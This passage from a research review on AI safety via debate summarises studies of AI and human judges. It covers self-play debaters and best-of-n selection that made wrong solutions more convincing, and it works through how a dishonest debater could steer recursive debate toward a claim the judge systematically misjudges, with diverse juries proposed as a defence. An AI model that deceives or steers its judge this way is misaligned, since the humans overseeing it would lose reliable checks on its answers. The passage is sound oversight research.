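Two other studies are consistent with Kenton's. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that an AI judge became more accurate when its debaters had trained to win. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated training by choosing the most convincing of up to 20 solutions. Without a critic, this made solutions more convincing but less accurate, and adding a critic removed the effect. This second study used only ten programming questions.

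All four studies used AI judges. A person would probably notice text in a solution that is made to look like the judge's own, but might be just as vulnerable to a confident critic. A person would also tire after far fewer debates. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found that human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical evidence from a debate, though few judges gave each kind of reason.

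### When a debater can look for the judge's errors

Some forms of debate break a difficult claim into smaller ones until the judge can assess one directly. The debaters influence which small claim the judge sees, so even a judge who is nearly always right may be easy to mislead if a debater can steer the debate to a claim the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any of 100. If the errors are random lapses, the judge can usually correct them by reconsidering the claim a few times. If they are systematic, the judge will make the same mistake every time. The debater then needs to find only one claim that the judge gets wrong, and the chance that the 100 include at least one is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

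Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, which shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and suggests that diverse juries might help. In the example, suppose three jurors vote, and each misjudges an unrelated 1% of claims. The debater now needs a claim that fools at least two of them, and the chance that at least one of the 100 claims will do so is only about 3%. If all three jurors misjudge the same claims, the chance remains 63%.

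Carro and colleagues tested AI juries and found some support for this. When all the jurors were copies of one model, increasing their number from three to seven did not significantly change their accuracy. Discussion raised the accuracy of diverse seven-member juries from 58% to 64%, while uniform ones went from 51% to 48%. The diverse juries combined different models with different simulated personalities, so it isn't clear which helped. The debaters also argued for fixed positions and weren't trained to find the jurors' blind spots, which makes this a much easier test than the one Voudouris and colleagues have in mind.

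In a separate paper, *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have barely examined the human judgments that alignment training depends on. The bottlenecks they list include biased judgment, limited attention and a lack of expertise to verify answers.
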